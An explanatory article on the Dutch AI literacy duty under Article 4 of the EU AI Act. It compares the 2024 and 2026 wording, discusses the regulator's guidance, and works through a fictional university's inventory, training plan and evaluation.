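# AI-geletterdheid: the AI literacy duty in the Netherlands

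## What "AI-geletterdheid" means and what Article 4 requires

*AI-geletterdheid* is the official Dutch term for "AI literacy" in the AI Act (*AI-verordening*), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 4 applies, with a few exceptions, to every Dutch organisation that supplies AI systems or uses them in its work. Under the wording in force since 27 July 2026, these organisations must take measures that support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who run or use AI systems on their behalf. They must fit the measures to what these people already know, the setting in which they will use the systems, and the people they will use them on. They do not have to bring any employee up to a fixed level.

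The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and for almost eighteen months organisations worked under the original Article 4 (the 2024 text), which required more than its replacement (the 2026 text). Much of the Dutch guidance dates from that first period, including both guides by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority and coordinating supervisor for algorithms and AI, and a white paper for the public sector by the consultancy PBLQ (2025). Anyone using these documents has to check their guidance on a "sufficient level" against the 2026 text.

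Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider (*aanbieder*) develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer (*gebruiksverantwoordelijke*) uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Eduverse's copy of the consolidated Act, defines both roles to include companies, public authorities and individuals. A housing association that buys a chatbot for its tenants is a deployer. The firm that sells the chatbot under its own brand is the provider, and it also becomes a deployer if its own helpdesk uses the chatbot.

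Older Dutch documents use other words for the deployer, which can be confusing. The Europees Parlement (2023) used *gebruiker* when it described AI literacy, while the March version of *De wet op de artificiële intelligentie* (Europees Parlement, 2024) uses *exploitant*.

### The definition

*Geletterdheid* traditionally means being able to read and write. Kennisnet, the public body that advises Dutch schools on technology, described in *Achtergrond en totstandkoming raamwerk AI-geletterdheid* how the word spread to *digitale geletterdheid*, the knowledge and skills to use digital technology and media, and more recently to AI. It found no generally accepted definition of *AI-geletterdheid*. The term is the same in Flemish usage, and Smals Research's Belgian page *AI literacy* uses it for the Article 4 duty.

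Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of the opportunities and risks of AI and the harm it can cause. The definition takes account of each group's rights and obligations under the Act, so a developer and a job applicant don't need to know the same things.

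In Dutch, the three nouns in the definition are *vaardigheden, kennis en begrip* (skills, knowledge and understanding). The Dutch wording goes back to a draft recital from June 2023, in which the European Parliament described literacy as what enables people "met kennis van zaken AI-systemen in te zetten" (to deploy AI systems knowledgeably) and to become "bewuster" (more aware) of opportunities, risks and possible harm. The draft still used the term *gebruikers* (users), so a policy document that needs the Dutch definition should quote Article 3(56) from the Official Journal instead.

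All this is rather abstract. The Dutch interior ministry made it more concrete in Ministerie van BZK's *AI Verordening Blauwdruk Geletterdheidsprogramma*, where it listed what people should have insight into, depending on their role:

- the correct application of technical elements while a system is in development
- the measures to take while a system is in use
- the right way to interpret a system's output
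- the impact of AI decisions on people
- the knowledge that compliance with the Act and its enforcement call for

The ministry drew up this list to explain the "sufficient level" in the 2024 text. The list can no longer serve as a threshold, but it still describes the subject matter because the 2026 amendment did not change the definition in Article 3(56).

The definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56) includes affected persons, such as an applicant whose letter a system ranks or a tenant whose complaint it sorts. Article 4, however, requires an organisation to work on the literacy only of its staff and others who act on its behalf. When the organisation decides what these people should learn, it must consider the people on whom the system will be used.

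### The 2024 and 2026 texts compared

The new wording came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which simplifies and postpones parts of the AI Act. The table compares the Dutch text from 2024, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) quoted it in an endnote to *Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid*, with the Dutch text from 2026, taken from *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (Europees Parlement en Raad, 2026).

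| | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "Aanbieders en gebruiksverantwoordelijken" (providers and deployers) | Same |
| What they do | "nemen maatregelen" (take measures) | Same |
| Qualification | "zoveel als mogelijk" (as far as possible) | Deleted |
| Aim | "te zorgen voor een toereikend niveau" (to ensure a sufficient level) of AI literacy | "de ontwikkeling van AI-geletterdheid" (the development of AI literacy) "te ondersteunen" (to support) |
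| For whom | Staff and others who "namens hen AI-systemen exploiteren en gebruiken" (operate and use AI systems on their behalf) | Same |
| What to take into account | Technical knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom the organisation will use the system | Same |
| Limit | None | No duty to "waarborgen" (guarantee) "een bepaald niveau" (a particular level) |

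The 2026 text keeps the words that create the obligation, *nemen maatregelen* ("take measures"), so an organisation that uses AI and does nothing about its staff's knowledge breaches it, as it would have breached the 2024 text. What counts as doing enough has changed. Under the 2024 text, an organisation had to aim for a level of AI literacy sufficient for the system and the role, and could argue that it had gone as far as possible, whereas the 2026 text requires it to support the development of that literacy. If an employee takes a well-chosen course and still misreads a system's output, that alone does not prove a breach.

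The factors in the second-to-last row are unchanged, and with the required level removed, they are the most concrete standard left in the article. Giving everybody the same e-learning module, from the receptionist to the recruiter who screens candidates with AI, is hard to reconcile with a duty to take account of experience and context. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, similarly says that there are no standard training measures, that organisations need not guarantee a level for any individual, and that the organisation's context is fundamental.

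The word *waarborgen* ("ensure") has obscured how big the change was. In its first guide, of February 2025, the AP wrote that providers and deployers had to have AI literacy "gewaarborgd" as of 2 February, although the endnote to that sentence includes the qualification "zoveel als mogelijk". The plain-language summary in the European Commission's *Article 4* omits the English counterpart, "to their best extent", which appears in the legal text just below. Recital 8 of the Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) describes the old article as a duty "to ensure AI literacy of their staff", again without the qualification, and the Dutch version of the recital uses *waarborgen*.

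So the two texts are closer than a reader of recital 8 would think. The 2024 text required a best effort towards a sufficient level of AI literacy, but never a guaranteed result. Organisations no longer have to aim for that level. The change looks sharper in Dutch than in English because the Dutch version uses *waarborgen* both for the old duty and for what the new one does not require, while the English version uses "ensure" for the first and "guarantee" for the second.

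A second, smaller mismatch is that the English disclaimer refers to the literacy "of any individual", while the Dutch one refers only to "personen". A reader of the English text could argue that an organisation is still responsible for the general level of a department, since the disclaimer covers only individuals. That argument seems weak in either language, because the first paragraph of the new article sets no level for anyone.

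### Is "exploiteren en gebruiken" narrower than the English?

The Dutch text of Article 4 covers outsiders who themselves run and use AI systems for the organisation. The English text covers more people, because it refers to persons "dealing with the operation and use of AI systems on their behalf". An outside specialist whom a municipality hires to check its fraud-detection model for bias every quarter deals with the operation of the system, but few Dutch speakers would say that she *exploiteert* (runs) or *gebruikt* (uses) it.

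The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has used both wordings. Its first guide refers to others who "gebruiken" (use) AI systems on the organisation's behalf. Its second guide, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), refers to people who "betrokken zijn bij de werking of inzet" of a system (are involved in its working or deployment), which comes close to the English. Both guides are based on the 2024 text, but they remain useful here because this phrase did not change in 2026.

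All language versions of an EU regulation have equal force, and where they diverge, courts look to the purpose of the rule. Recital 8 gives the purpose as equipping people to make informed decisions about the deployment of AI systems, and that favours the wider reading. The Dutch wording is narrower on paper, then, but an organisation would be unwise to build a defence on it. The gap matters mostly for outsiders, because employees already fall under *personeel*. (One could argue from the words "andere personen" that the article has only those employees in view who work with AI themselves. The AP's "betrokken bij" points the other way.)

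### How the wording came about

AI literacy entered the Act through the European Parliament, which added a recital on it to the Commission's draft on 14 June 2023. The Parliament expected literacy to benefit democratic control of AI, and wanted the Commission, the member states, providers and users to promote it together in all sectors of society, for people of all ages. Recital 20 of the final Act, which Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* prints beside the 2024 text, still refers to democratic control, but Article 4 makes only providers and deployers responsible for AI literacy.

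On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this general duty from organisations. Under Europese Commissie's *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2025), the Commission and the member states would instead "encourage" (*aansporen*) organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Deployers of high-risk AI systems, the categories with the Act's heaviest requirements, would still have training obligations. The Commission argued that a uniform duty was ineffective because it did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that it created an extra burden, above all for smaller firms.

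The evidence behind those reasons is hard to weigh. The Commission cited stakeholders' experiences and "data" on the burden, but the recital contains no figures. Its consultations on its digital rules, including a panel that drew 106 written replies from small and medium-sized enterprises, covered far more than literacy. It made no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Its savings estimate of roughly 297 to 433 million euros covers the whole proposal.

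In the Netherlands, members of the liberal party D66 in the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, noted that the cabinet had not yet taken a position on the literacy changes and asked how it weighed the shift of responsibility from companies to governments. The question was reasonable, because a ministry that only encourages training has no control over which system an employer chooses or who works with it.

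The compromise kept the AI literacy obligation but dropped the "sufficient level", which the Commission had wanted to keep without the obligation. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The Commission had called a general duty ineffective in itself, but in recital 8 the European Parliament and the Council objected only to "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level". They kept the Commission's point about the burden on smaller enterprises and its remark that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions.

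### New tasks for the Commission, the member states and the AI Board

The 2026 text has two further paragraphs, which again give governments a role. The Commission and the member states must support and facilitate the efforts of providers and deployers, small and medium-sized enterprises in particular. Recital 8 mentions training opportunities, information and the exchange of good practices as ways to do so.

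The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply on a central information platform. In its 2025 proposal, it described the website of its AI Act Service Desk as such a platform. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations to help the Commission and the member states. These must include common objectives and take account of European competence frameworks, such as the DigComp framework for citizens' digital skills. Employers can use the recommendations, but Article 4 does not require them to do so.

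The regulation sets no deadline for the examples or recommendations, although it does set dates for other work, such as 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their sale. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* describes an earlier repository of more than 40 initiatives from companies and public bodies. The first batch came from a survey, held between December 2024 and February 2025, of organisations that had made pledges under the AI Pact, the Commission's voluntary scheme for early compliance. These organisations were working from the 2024 text, so their programmes illustrate good practice but don't show the minimum now required. It is unconfirmed whether the newly promised examples and recommendations have been published, so the Service Desk site is worth checking before drawing up a programme.

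### Who is covered

Article 4 applies to AI systems of every risk class within the Act's scope, so it covers a writing assistant as well as a recruitment tool. *Compulsory or optional?*, by the law firm CMS, notes that it is one of the very few provisions that apply to all of them. CMS was writing about the 2024 text, but the 2026 text also refers to "AI systems" without distinction.

Article 4 does not apply to systems that fall outside the Act. The main exclusions in Eduverse's consolidated text are systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. Those transparency rules cover chatbots and generated content, so an open-source licence often will not exempt a system.

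Article 4 does not apply to high-risk systems in certain regulated products, which are subject to only a handful of other articles. The European Parliament and Council added machinery to that group in 2026. For a high-risk safety component in an industrial robot, neither the builder nor the factory that uses it has a literacy duty under Article 4, but the factory does have one for the AI tools in its planning office.

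The duty also applies regardless of an organisation's size. Small and medium-sized enterprises appear in the new article only as recipients of support. Their finances can affect how much they do, as the AP wrote in its first guide, under the 2024 text, that the necessary measures depend on an organisation's financial means. A self-employed bookkeeper who uses AI for clients is also a deployer, but the article requires little of someone who works entirely alone because it concerns staff and others who act on the deployer's behalf.

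A company's duty extends to contractors who work with an AI system on its behalf. If agency workers answer customers with the company's AI tool, the company must include them in its measures, even though another firm pays their wages. But a translation bureau that runs its own AI software and delivers only the finished text uses the system under its own authority. That makes the bureau the deployer, so it is responsible for its translators' AI literacy.

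## Taking stock of AI systems and setting learning goals

The AP has written two guides for organisations that have to work on AI literacy. *Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid* (Getting started with AI literacy) sets out a four-step, multi-year plan: identify, set goals, carry out and evaluate. *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* explains the same steps in more detail, using the replies to a call for input in April 2025 and a seminar that June. The English version is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Building AI literacy* (2025).

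The first guide is dated both January and February 2025. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) announced it on 30 January 2025 and dates it to January in its second guide. But the cover is dated February, and the AP attached the guide to its report on AI and algorithm risks of that month.

Neither guide is binding. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called its plan a first structure, said it was not an exhaustive list or a checklist, and acknowledged that the law does not specify which measures to take. Skipping a step is not in itself a breach of Article 4, nor does completing all four prove compliance. The steps are still hard to avoid in practice, because Article 4 requires organisations to take account of the context in which staff use AI, and they cannot do that without knowing which systems their staff use.

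Both guides were written under the 2024 text and call for a sufficient level of AI literacy. An organisation can now treat that level as a target it sets for itself.

The AP set four preconditions for the plan: the board must adopt it, give it a budget, make someone responsible for carrying it out, and schedule regular progress reports. The AP suggested that large organisations in particular appoint an AI officer, so that departments don't each leave the work to another. A firm of ten people could probably settle all four points in one meeting.

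### Step 1: identify

The organisation first lists its AI systems. The AP suggests starting from the GDPR processing register (*AVG-verwerkingsregister*), the record an organisation keeps of how it handles personal data. The register is a sensible place to look for the systems with the greatest effect on people, since software that ranks applicants or flags benefit claims must process personal data. But it describes processing operations, often without naming the software, and leaves out tools that handle no personal data.

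*Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025) lists other places for government bodies to search: the public algorithm register, lists of applications and software contracts, and earlier inventories of automated decisions. It also advises asking the purchasing, IT and control departments, the privacy officer and the head of information security. The guide, which the interior ministry publishes, starts with all algorithms and only then identifies which are AI systems, because an organisation's own idea of "AI" may not match the Act's definition. The whole search can take several months.

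In its second guide, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that it expects organisations to have at least a picture of:

- each system, including its purpose, whether that purpose is desirable, and how autonomously the system works
- the risks to people's fundamental rights, safety and health in the setting where the organisation uses it
- who works with which system, what these people need to know and what they know already
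- the opportunities and ambitions the organisation has for AI

The ministry's guide recommends recording eight items per system: name, entry in the algorithm register, purpose, the wider process, risk class, the organisation's role, supplier and status. The list does not include the system's autonomy or the people who work with it. A public body that already keeps such a list has to add both before it can use the list for AI literacy.

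Autonomy matters because it determines when a person can still catch an error. If a system only makes a prediction, an employee has to interpret it before anything happens. If the system sends a letter or changes a file itself, the employee has to know beforehand what it may do, how to stop it and who answers for the result. In answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government warned that it can become unclear who is responsible for an autonomous AI assistant's actions. It also pointed to privacy and security risks, especially when the assistant has wide access to apps and information.

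The last part of this step is a baseline measurement (*nulmeting*) of what staff know. The AP suggests a survey across the whole organisation, covering technical, social, ethical and practical knowledge. The results help to set goals and later serve as a point of comparison. The AP, citing the Commission, also noted that organisations do not have to measure each individual's level, so results per group are enough. People who overestimate their knowledge will also do so on a survey, so a short practice case gives better information for the riskiest systems.

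### Step 2: set goals

The organisation then ranks its systems by risk and decides what each role must know. The AP asks for concrete, measurable goals, with higher priority as the risk rises. A weak paragraph in a newsletter wastes a minute of the reader's time, but an applicant can lose a place or a job because of a wrong score, and the employee who reads that score may be the only person able to question it.

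A system with more autonomy does not always carry more risk. A scheduling assistant may book rooms without asking anyone and do little harm, while an admissions test that only advises can alter somebody's career. The AP does not say how to weigh risk against autonomy. It seems safer to rank systems first by their effect on people, then use autonomy to decide between those with similar effects.

Learning goals differ by role because people have different gaps in their knowledge. A developer, in the AP's example, usually knows enough about a system's technical functions but less about its possible ethical consequences. The opposite may be true of a lawyer or case worker. The AP also recommends having a specialist or centre of expertise to answer staff questions, and a working culture in which staff can safely discuss mistakes.

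Staff who do not use a system need to know much less about it. According to the AP, they have to know that the organisation uses it and why, but not exactly how it works. The AP says this knowledge allows directors, line managers, complaints handlers, controllers and communications advisers to take better responsibility in their own jobs. A complaints handler who has never heard of the admissions test will treat a rejected applicant's letter as a complaint about a colleague, so nobody will check the score.

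### The separate rule for overseers of high-risk systems

The Act has a second, stricter rule about knowledge for high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The 2026 amendment did not change this sentence. The European Parliament and Council limited the new disclaimer in Article 4 to "this obligation", so it does not soften the rule for overseers. An organisation that appoints an untrained overseer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it offered a course.

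The start date has moved. In October 2025 the AP described the rule as something the Act "requires", but under the final Omnibus, published by the European Union, it applies from:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and admission to education
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems connected to regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

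Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards. There is a backstop for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (Read literally, this transitional provision exempts older high-risk systems from the whole Act except its prohibitions, and therefore from Article 4 too. That would be an odd outcome for a literacy duty that has applied since 2025, and no employer should plan around it.)

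The inventory from step 1 is also useful for another obligation with the same start date, the fundamental rights impact assessment, because an organisation can only plan this assessment for systems it knows it has. Certain organisations must carry it out before they use a high-risk system, and in August 2026 the AP urged them to start preparing (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

### How the interior ministry's blueprint compares

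Government organisations can also use a template for a complete programme, *Blauwdruk AI-geletterdheidsprogramma* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025). Version 1.1, from August 2025, divides the work into seven phases. Preparation, analysis, design and launch happen once, and then execution, evaluation and redesign repeat. Like the AP's guides, the blueprint refers to the 2024 text. Its stated aim of an "adequate level" for everyone involved goes further than the current law.

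Both approaches are based on understanding the AI systems and the people, then fitting the learning to both. They differ mainly in how much they prescribe.

| | AP guides | Ministry blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | All providers and deployers | Mainly government organisations, which adapt it |
| Board decision and responsible person | Preconditions for the plan | Actions in the preparation phase |
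| Grouping of staff | By role and by the risk of the system | By responsibility, and by high, middle or low risk |
| Baseline measurement | Survey across the organisation | Self-assessment tool, after the organisation has identified its groups |
| Goals | Concrete and measurable | Learning goals per group, with indicators, an owner and a reporting frequency |

The blueprint is probably too demanding for a small company. It is useful to a ministry or large municipality because it lists aids and an expected result for each action, which the AP does not, so somebody can check whether that result exists. It also covers people who approve, buy or oversee a system, as well as those who use it.

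*Factsheet AI-geletterdheid voor inkopers* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025), written for buyers, links to model contract terms for AI, a guide to buying algorithms, the algorithm register and tools for impact assessments. The AP also mentions specialised training for people who purchase AI. The purchasing stage deserves this attention because a buyer can still ask the supplier for clear instructions and training material before the organisation signs a contract.

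### A worked example: the university

The AP's first guide contains a short case about a university where a lecturer prepares teaching material with generative AI and HR staff use an online test that profiles applicants for a prestigious programme. The AP gives no numbers. The figures and other details below are invented to show what the two steps could produce.

The university has 400 staff, of whom 300 use a text assistant. Eight of those 300 work in HR and also use the admissions test, and two contractors help them with it in the busy months. The other 100 employees use neither system. The plan covers all 400 staff and the two contractors, 402 people in total.

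| Inventory | Admissions test | Text assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where the university found it | GDPR processing register | Software contract |
| Purpose | Score applicants for a selective programme | Draft teaching material and letters |
| University's role | Deployer | Deployer |
| Autonomy | Gives a score; HR decides | Gives a draft; the user edits it |
| Possible harm | Unfair rejection, discrimination | Errors or bias in teaching material, leaked personal data |
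| Risk class | High-risk | Not high-risk for this purpose |
| People who work with it | 8 staff, 2 contractors | 300 staff |
| Rank | 1 | 2 |

The test is high-risk because its supplier intends it for admission to education, a use listed in Annex III. The Act has exceptions, such as for systems that only do preparatory work, but van Ham and colleagues explained in the inventory guide that these never apply to a system that profiles people. HR therefore cannot lower the ranking by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

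The text assistant comes second, although it has thirty times as many users. Its classification applies only to the purpose listed in the table. Annex III also covers systems for evaluating learning results, so if lecturers start grading essays with the assistant, the university has to assess that use separately.

In the baseline measurement, three of the ten people who work with the test can explain what its score predicts. Of the 300 users of the text assistant, 120 report that they always check its factual statements. The university then sets these goals:

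| Role | Goal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 HR staff | All can explain what the score does and doesn't measure, and spot a misleading score in a practice file | Before the next admissions round |
| 2 contractors | The same, for the tasks they perform | Before their first working day on the test |
| 300 users of the text assistant | At least 240 check facts before use; all know which personal data they may not enter | Within a year |
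| 100 staff who use neither | All know that the university uses both systems, why, and where to send questions | Within three months |

For the text assistant, the university can use the AP's newer resources. Digital Government's *Working with generative AI?* (2026) describes a checklist and a longer guide on how the GDPR applies to generative AI.

None of these targets is a legal minimum. If only 200 users check their facts after a year, the university has missed its own goal and should find out why.

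The university must also choose its overseers for the admissions test. The eight HR employees are the obvious candidates, if they are allowed to set a score aside. A contractor who knows the test just as well would be unsuitable if they had to ask permission for every deviation, because Article 26 also requires overseers to have authority. If the test is already in service by December 2027 and its design does not change, this duty may not apply until 2030, or at all. That depends on whether the supplier intended the test for public authorities and whether the university counts as one, but training the overseers now is cheaper than litigating those questions.

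### Two mistakes and how to recognise them

The first mistake is to give everyone the same course and nothing more. At the university, 402 people would learn how to write a good prompt, but the ten who score applicants would learn nothing about that task. A shared introduction is fine, and the AP wants some understanding across the whole organisation, but people with specific tasks need further training. According to the blueprint, a one-off training on "opportunities and risks" or a prompt course is not enough. This advice relied on the 2024 text but still holds under the 2026 text.

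An outsider can recognise this mistake quite easily. The plan doesn't name any systems, the only figure available is the percentage of staff who finished the module, and the trainer can't answer HR questions about the admissions test because they have never seen it.

An inventory can also miss tools that staff have adopted themselves. If a lecturer records oral exams with a free transcription app, the purchasing department will not know about it and the privacy officer will not find it in the register. In the AP's call for input, organisations worried that employees were using AI applications without sufficient control or guidance. It is debatable whether an employer is the deployer of an app it never approved, but the Act's exemption for purely personal use is unlikely to apply because the lecturer uses the app for work.

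A list of AI systems is suspect if every system on it has a contract and a supplier's invoice, if it has not changed for a year, or if it omits AI functions that suppliers have since added to existing software. Expense claims for AI subscriptions can also point to unlisted tools. The simplest remedy is to ask staff in the baseline survey which AI tools, including free ones, they used for work last month. People will answer honestly only if they expect no punishment, which is a practical reason for the safe working culture that the AP recommends. The university can then rank the transcription app like any other system, and either approve it with instructions or offer the lecturer something better.

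## Training staff, keeping records and checking results

After an organisation has ranked its AI systems and set its goals, it has to train people and check what they learned. These are steps 3 and 4 of the AP's plan, *uitvoeren* (carry out) and *evalueren* (evaluate). The AP's advice on both steps refers to the 2024 text but remains useful under the 2026 text.

### Step 3: carry out

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends awareness training on the ethical, technical and legal sides of AI, and specialist training for staff who work with AI systems, buy them or make decisions about them. The Bundesnetzagentur, whose page covers the 2026 text, suggests three stages: the basics of data and AI, the technology and risks of the systems the organisation uses, and training for each role. In a small firm, the first stage could be a one-hour talk.

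In the 2025 version of its questions and answers on AI literacy, which explains the 2024 text, the European Commission warned that relying on a system's instructions for use to train staff might be "ineffective and insufficient". It also wrote that employees who use ChatGPT for advertising copy or translations should know about hallucination, the tendency of such systems to make things up. People with a degree in AI normally need no further training, but an employer should still ask whether they know the risks of the systems it uses.

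A board member who approves a recruitment tool affects more applicants than any single recruiter does, so board members have to learn about AI too. In its second guide, the AP wrote that they should themselves know enough about how AI works and about its risks and opportunities.

The AP also suggests a policy document titled "Hoe gaan we om met AI?" (How do we deal with AI?), preferably as part of a wider AI strategy. Hollands Kroon, a municipality in North Holland, published such a policy, *Strategisch AI-Beleid*, in 2026. It still refers to the "sufficient level" of the 2024 text. All staff must report their use of AI systems to the Chief AI Officer or the head of information security, and outside partners must do so in advance. Officials review the policy every year.

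Staff and the public should also be able to find out which systems an organisation uses, so that they can ask critical questions. Hollands Kroon uses the public algorithm register for this. In its policy summary, it promises to register and publish all AI use, but the detailed rules require registration only for systems that affect residents or decisions. A text assistant for internal memos would not have to be registered, so employees would need another list to find it.

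Someone needs to be in charge of training, records and checks. The AP suggests appointing an AI officer, but the Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur have both confirmed that Article 4 does not require one. Appointing an officer also doesn't by itself settle who is responsible for training. Gemeente Hollands Kroon made AI literacy one of its seven strategic objectives and appointed a Chief AI Officer, but its list of roles doesn't assign staff training to that officer or to anyone else.

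### What to keep on file

Article 4 does not mention records or certificates. The Commission writes in its questions and answers that "There is no need for a certificate." Organisations can keep an internal record of training and other guidance instead. Clemens (2026) quotes the same answer in *EU AI Act Article 4*, a blog post for freelancers, using the version that the Commission updated on 27 July 2026, the day the 2026 text took effect.

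The European Commission also wrote in the 2025 version that Article 4 does not require measuring employees' knowledge. That must be even more true under the 2026 text. An organisation may still test people to find out whether a course worked.

An organisation may later need records to prove that it took measures. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends good records for this purpose and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. The AP also considers it important to document the approach and progress internally.

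A useful file contains:

- the inventory, baseline measurement and goals
- the board's decision, the budget and the name of the person responsible
- the type, content and duration of each measure, and who took part
- a short explanation of why each group received this training
- the results, and what the organisation changed because of them

The explanation in the fourth item needs more care than it usually seems to. Article 4 requires organisations to take account of people's experience and the context of use, and an attendance list cannot show that an organisation did so. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a policy brief from the think tank interface, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) recommend a written explanation of this kind for everyone whose role requires them to use AI.

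For people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, the brief recommends a documented assessment of each person's competence, repeated at least once a year or when the system changes. Article 4 doesn't require this, but the assessment would be good evidence of compliance with Article 26, which separately requires competent overseers. The brief still treats the 2026 amendment as provisional, but its advice on records doesn't depend on the old wording.

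A self-employed person can keep a much shorter file. Clemens suggests one page listing the AI tools, the risks and the precautions, plus a dated list of what the person has read, watched or tried out.

### Step 4: evaluate

The AP advises organisations to check regularly whether they are meeting their goals, for example through a yearly staff survey, periodic reports, or internal or external audits. The results belong in the reports to management, which can then set new goals and measures. The AP also lists an analysis of residual risk, the risk that remains after the organisation has taken its measures.

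Repeating the baseline survey is only useful if the important questions stay the same. If the first survey asked "Do you check facts?" and the second asks "Do you always check facts?", a drop in yes answers may come from the extra word. An audit covers what a survey can't, such as whether the inventory is complete and whether reviewers ever depart from a system's advice.

Some changes require new instructions before the next yearly survey. For example, if a supplier adds a function that sends letters without approval, the system's users need instructions before anyone switches the function on. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends refresher training for this kind of change.

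There is no reliable ready-made test for any of this. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. They cite a 2024 systematic review that found that the validated tests were made for students and the general population, and that researchers had examined few of them beyond basic validity. An employer therefore has to write its own questions, preferably about tasks its staff perform.

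### The university's first year

The fictional university now draws up a training plan for its staff and the two contractors:

| Who | What they learn | Hours each | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 staff and 2 contractors | Which two systems the university uses and why, what can go wrong, where to ask questions | 0.5 | First three months; contractors before they start |
| 300 users of the text assistant | How to check a generated text, which personal data to keep out of it | 2.5, including a refresher | Within the year |
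| 8 HR staff and 2 contractors | What the score measures, how to spot a misleading score and set it aside | 7 | Before the next admissions round; contractors before they start |
| 1 buyer and 3 board members | What to ask a supplier, when to refuse or stop a system | 2 | Before the next purchase |

The buyer and board members are among the 400 staff. The plan takes 1,029 hours in total. Of these, 750 go to the text assistant because it has so many users, even though the admissions test is the greater risk. The hours per person do match the risk. An HR employee, who uses both systems, receives ten hours of training, most lecturers receive three, and somebody who uses neither system receives half an hour.

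For teaching material, the university can look at AI-GO, a framework for AI literacy in education that the Dutch programme Npuls is developing. *Definities, wetgeving en frameworks* (2026), a page by HKU, the arts university in Utrecht, lists the framework and a guide to applying it.

After the training day for HR, the AI officer fills in a one-page record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and role | Admissions test; the university is the deployer |
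| Reason for this training | Highest-ranked risk; at the baseline, 3 of 10 could explain the score |
| Participants | 8 HR staff, 2 contractors; attendance list attached |
| Content | Explanation by the supplier, then 12 practice files, 3 with a misleading score |
| Date and duration | 14 January, 7 hours |
| Result | 9 of 10 can explain the score; 7 of 10 spotted every misleading score |
| Follow-up | The other three work alongside a colleague until they pass a new set of files |
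| Next review | Before the following admissions round, or sooner if the supplier changes the test |
| Responsible | AI officer |

At the end of the year, the university combines these results with those of a staff survey:

| What the university measured | Before | After | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can explain what the admissions score predicts | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Spots misleading scores in practice files | Not measured | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
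| Reports always checking the assistant's factual statements | 120 of 300 | 210 of the 250 who replied | 240 of 300 |
| Knows which personal data to keep out of the assistant | Not measured | 240 of the 250 who replied | 300 of 300 |
| Uses neither system, but knows about both and where to ask | Not measured | 88 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The result for the admissions test is the most useful because the university tested everybody who works with the system, on a task close to their real work, and knows which three people need more practice. But it tested them on the day of the training, so it doesn't know what they will remember when the applications arrive. The training also didn't produce the whole improvement, because one of the nine had replaced a colleague after the baseline and already knew the test from a previous job.

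The survey result for the text assistant looks better than it is. The goal was for 80% of all users, or 240 of 300, to always check facts. Of the 250 who replied, 210 (84%) report that they do. Meeting the goal would require another 30 from the 50 who did not reply, and people who ignore a survey about AI may well be less careful with it.

People also tend to overstate their good habits in surveys. The university therefore gives 40 randomly chosen users an AI-generated handout containing a wrong date, and only 22 of them (55%) correct it. With a sample this small, the figure for all users could be roughly 15 percentage points higher or lower, but even the upper end, about 70%, is below 80%. Some of the others may have checked the handout and missed the error, so the exercise measures skill as well as habit. Even so, the university would be unwise to report that it had reached its goal.

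The before-and-after comparison cannot show that the workshop caused the change in fact-checking either. If the supplier added links to sources during the year, checking became easier for everyone. The university could get better evidence by randomly choosing 150 users to train in the autumn, training the other 150 in the spring, and surveying both groups in between.

For Article 4, the file shows that the university took measures, fitted them to roles and risks, and acted on disappointing results, but not whether applicants were better off. To find that out, the university would have to examine the admissions decisions, including how often HR set a score aside and whether it was right to do so.

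### What is known about practice in the Netherlands

Figures about Dutch organisations are scarce. The main source is the AP's call for input of April 2025, but neither PONT Data&Privacy's *First results call for AI literacy* (2025) nor the AP's second guide gives the number of respondents. The guide also doesn't break the results down by sector, though it mentions that the use of generative AI is growing in education and services. The AP assumes that many respondents are front-runners, so the average organisation has probably done less.

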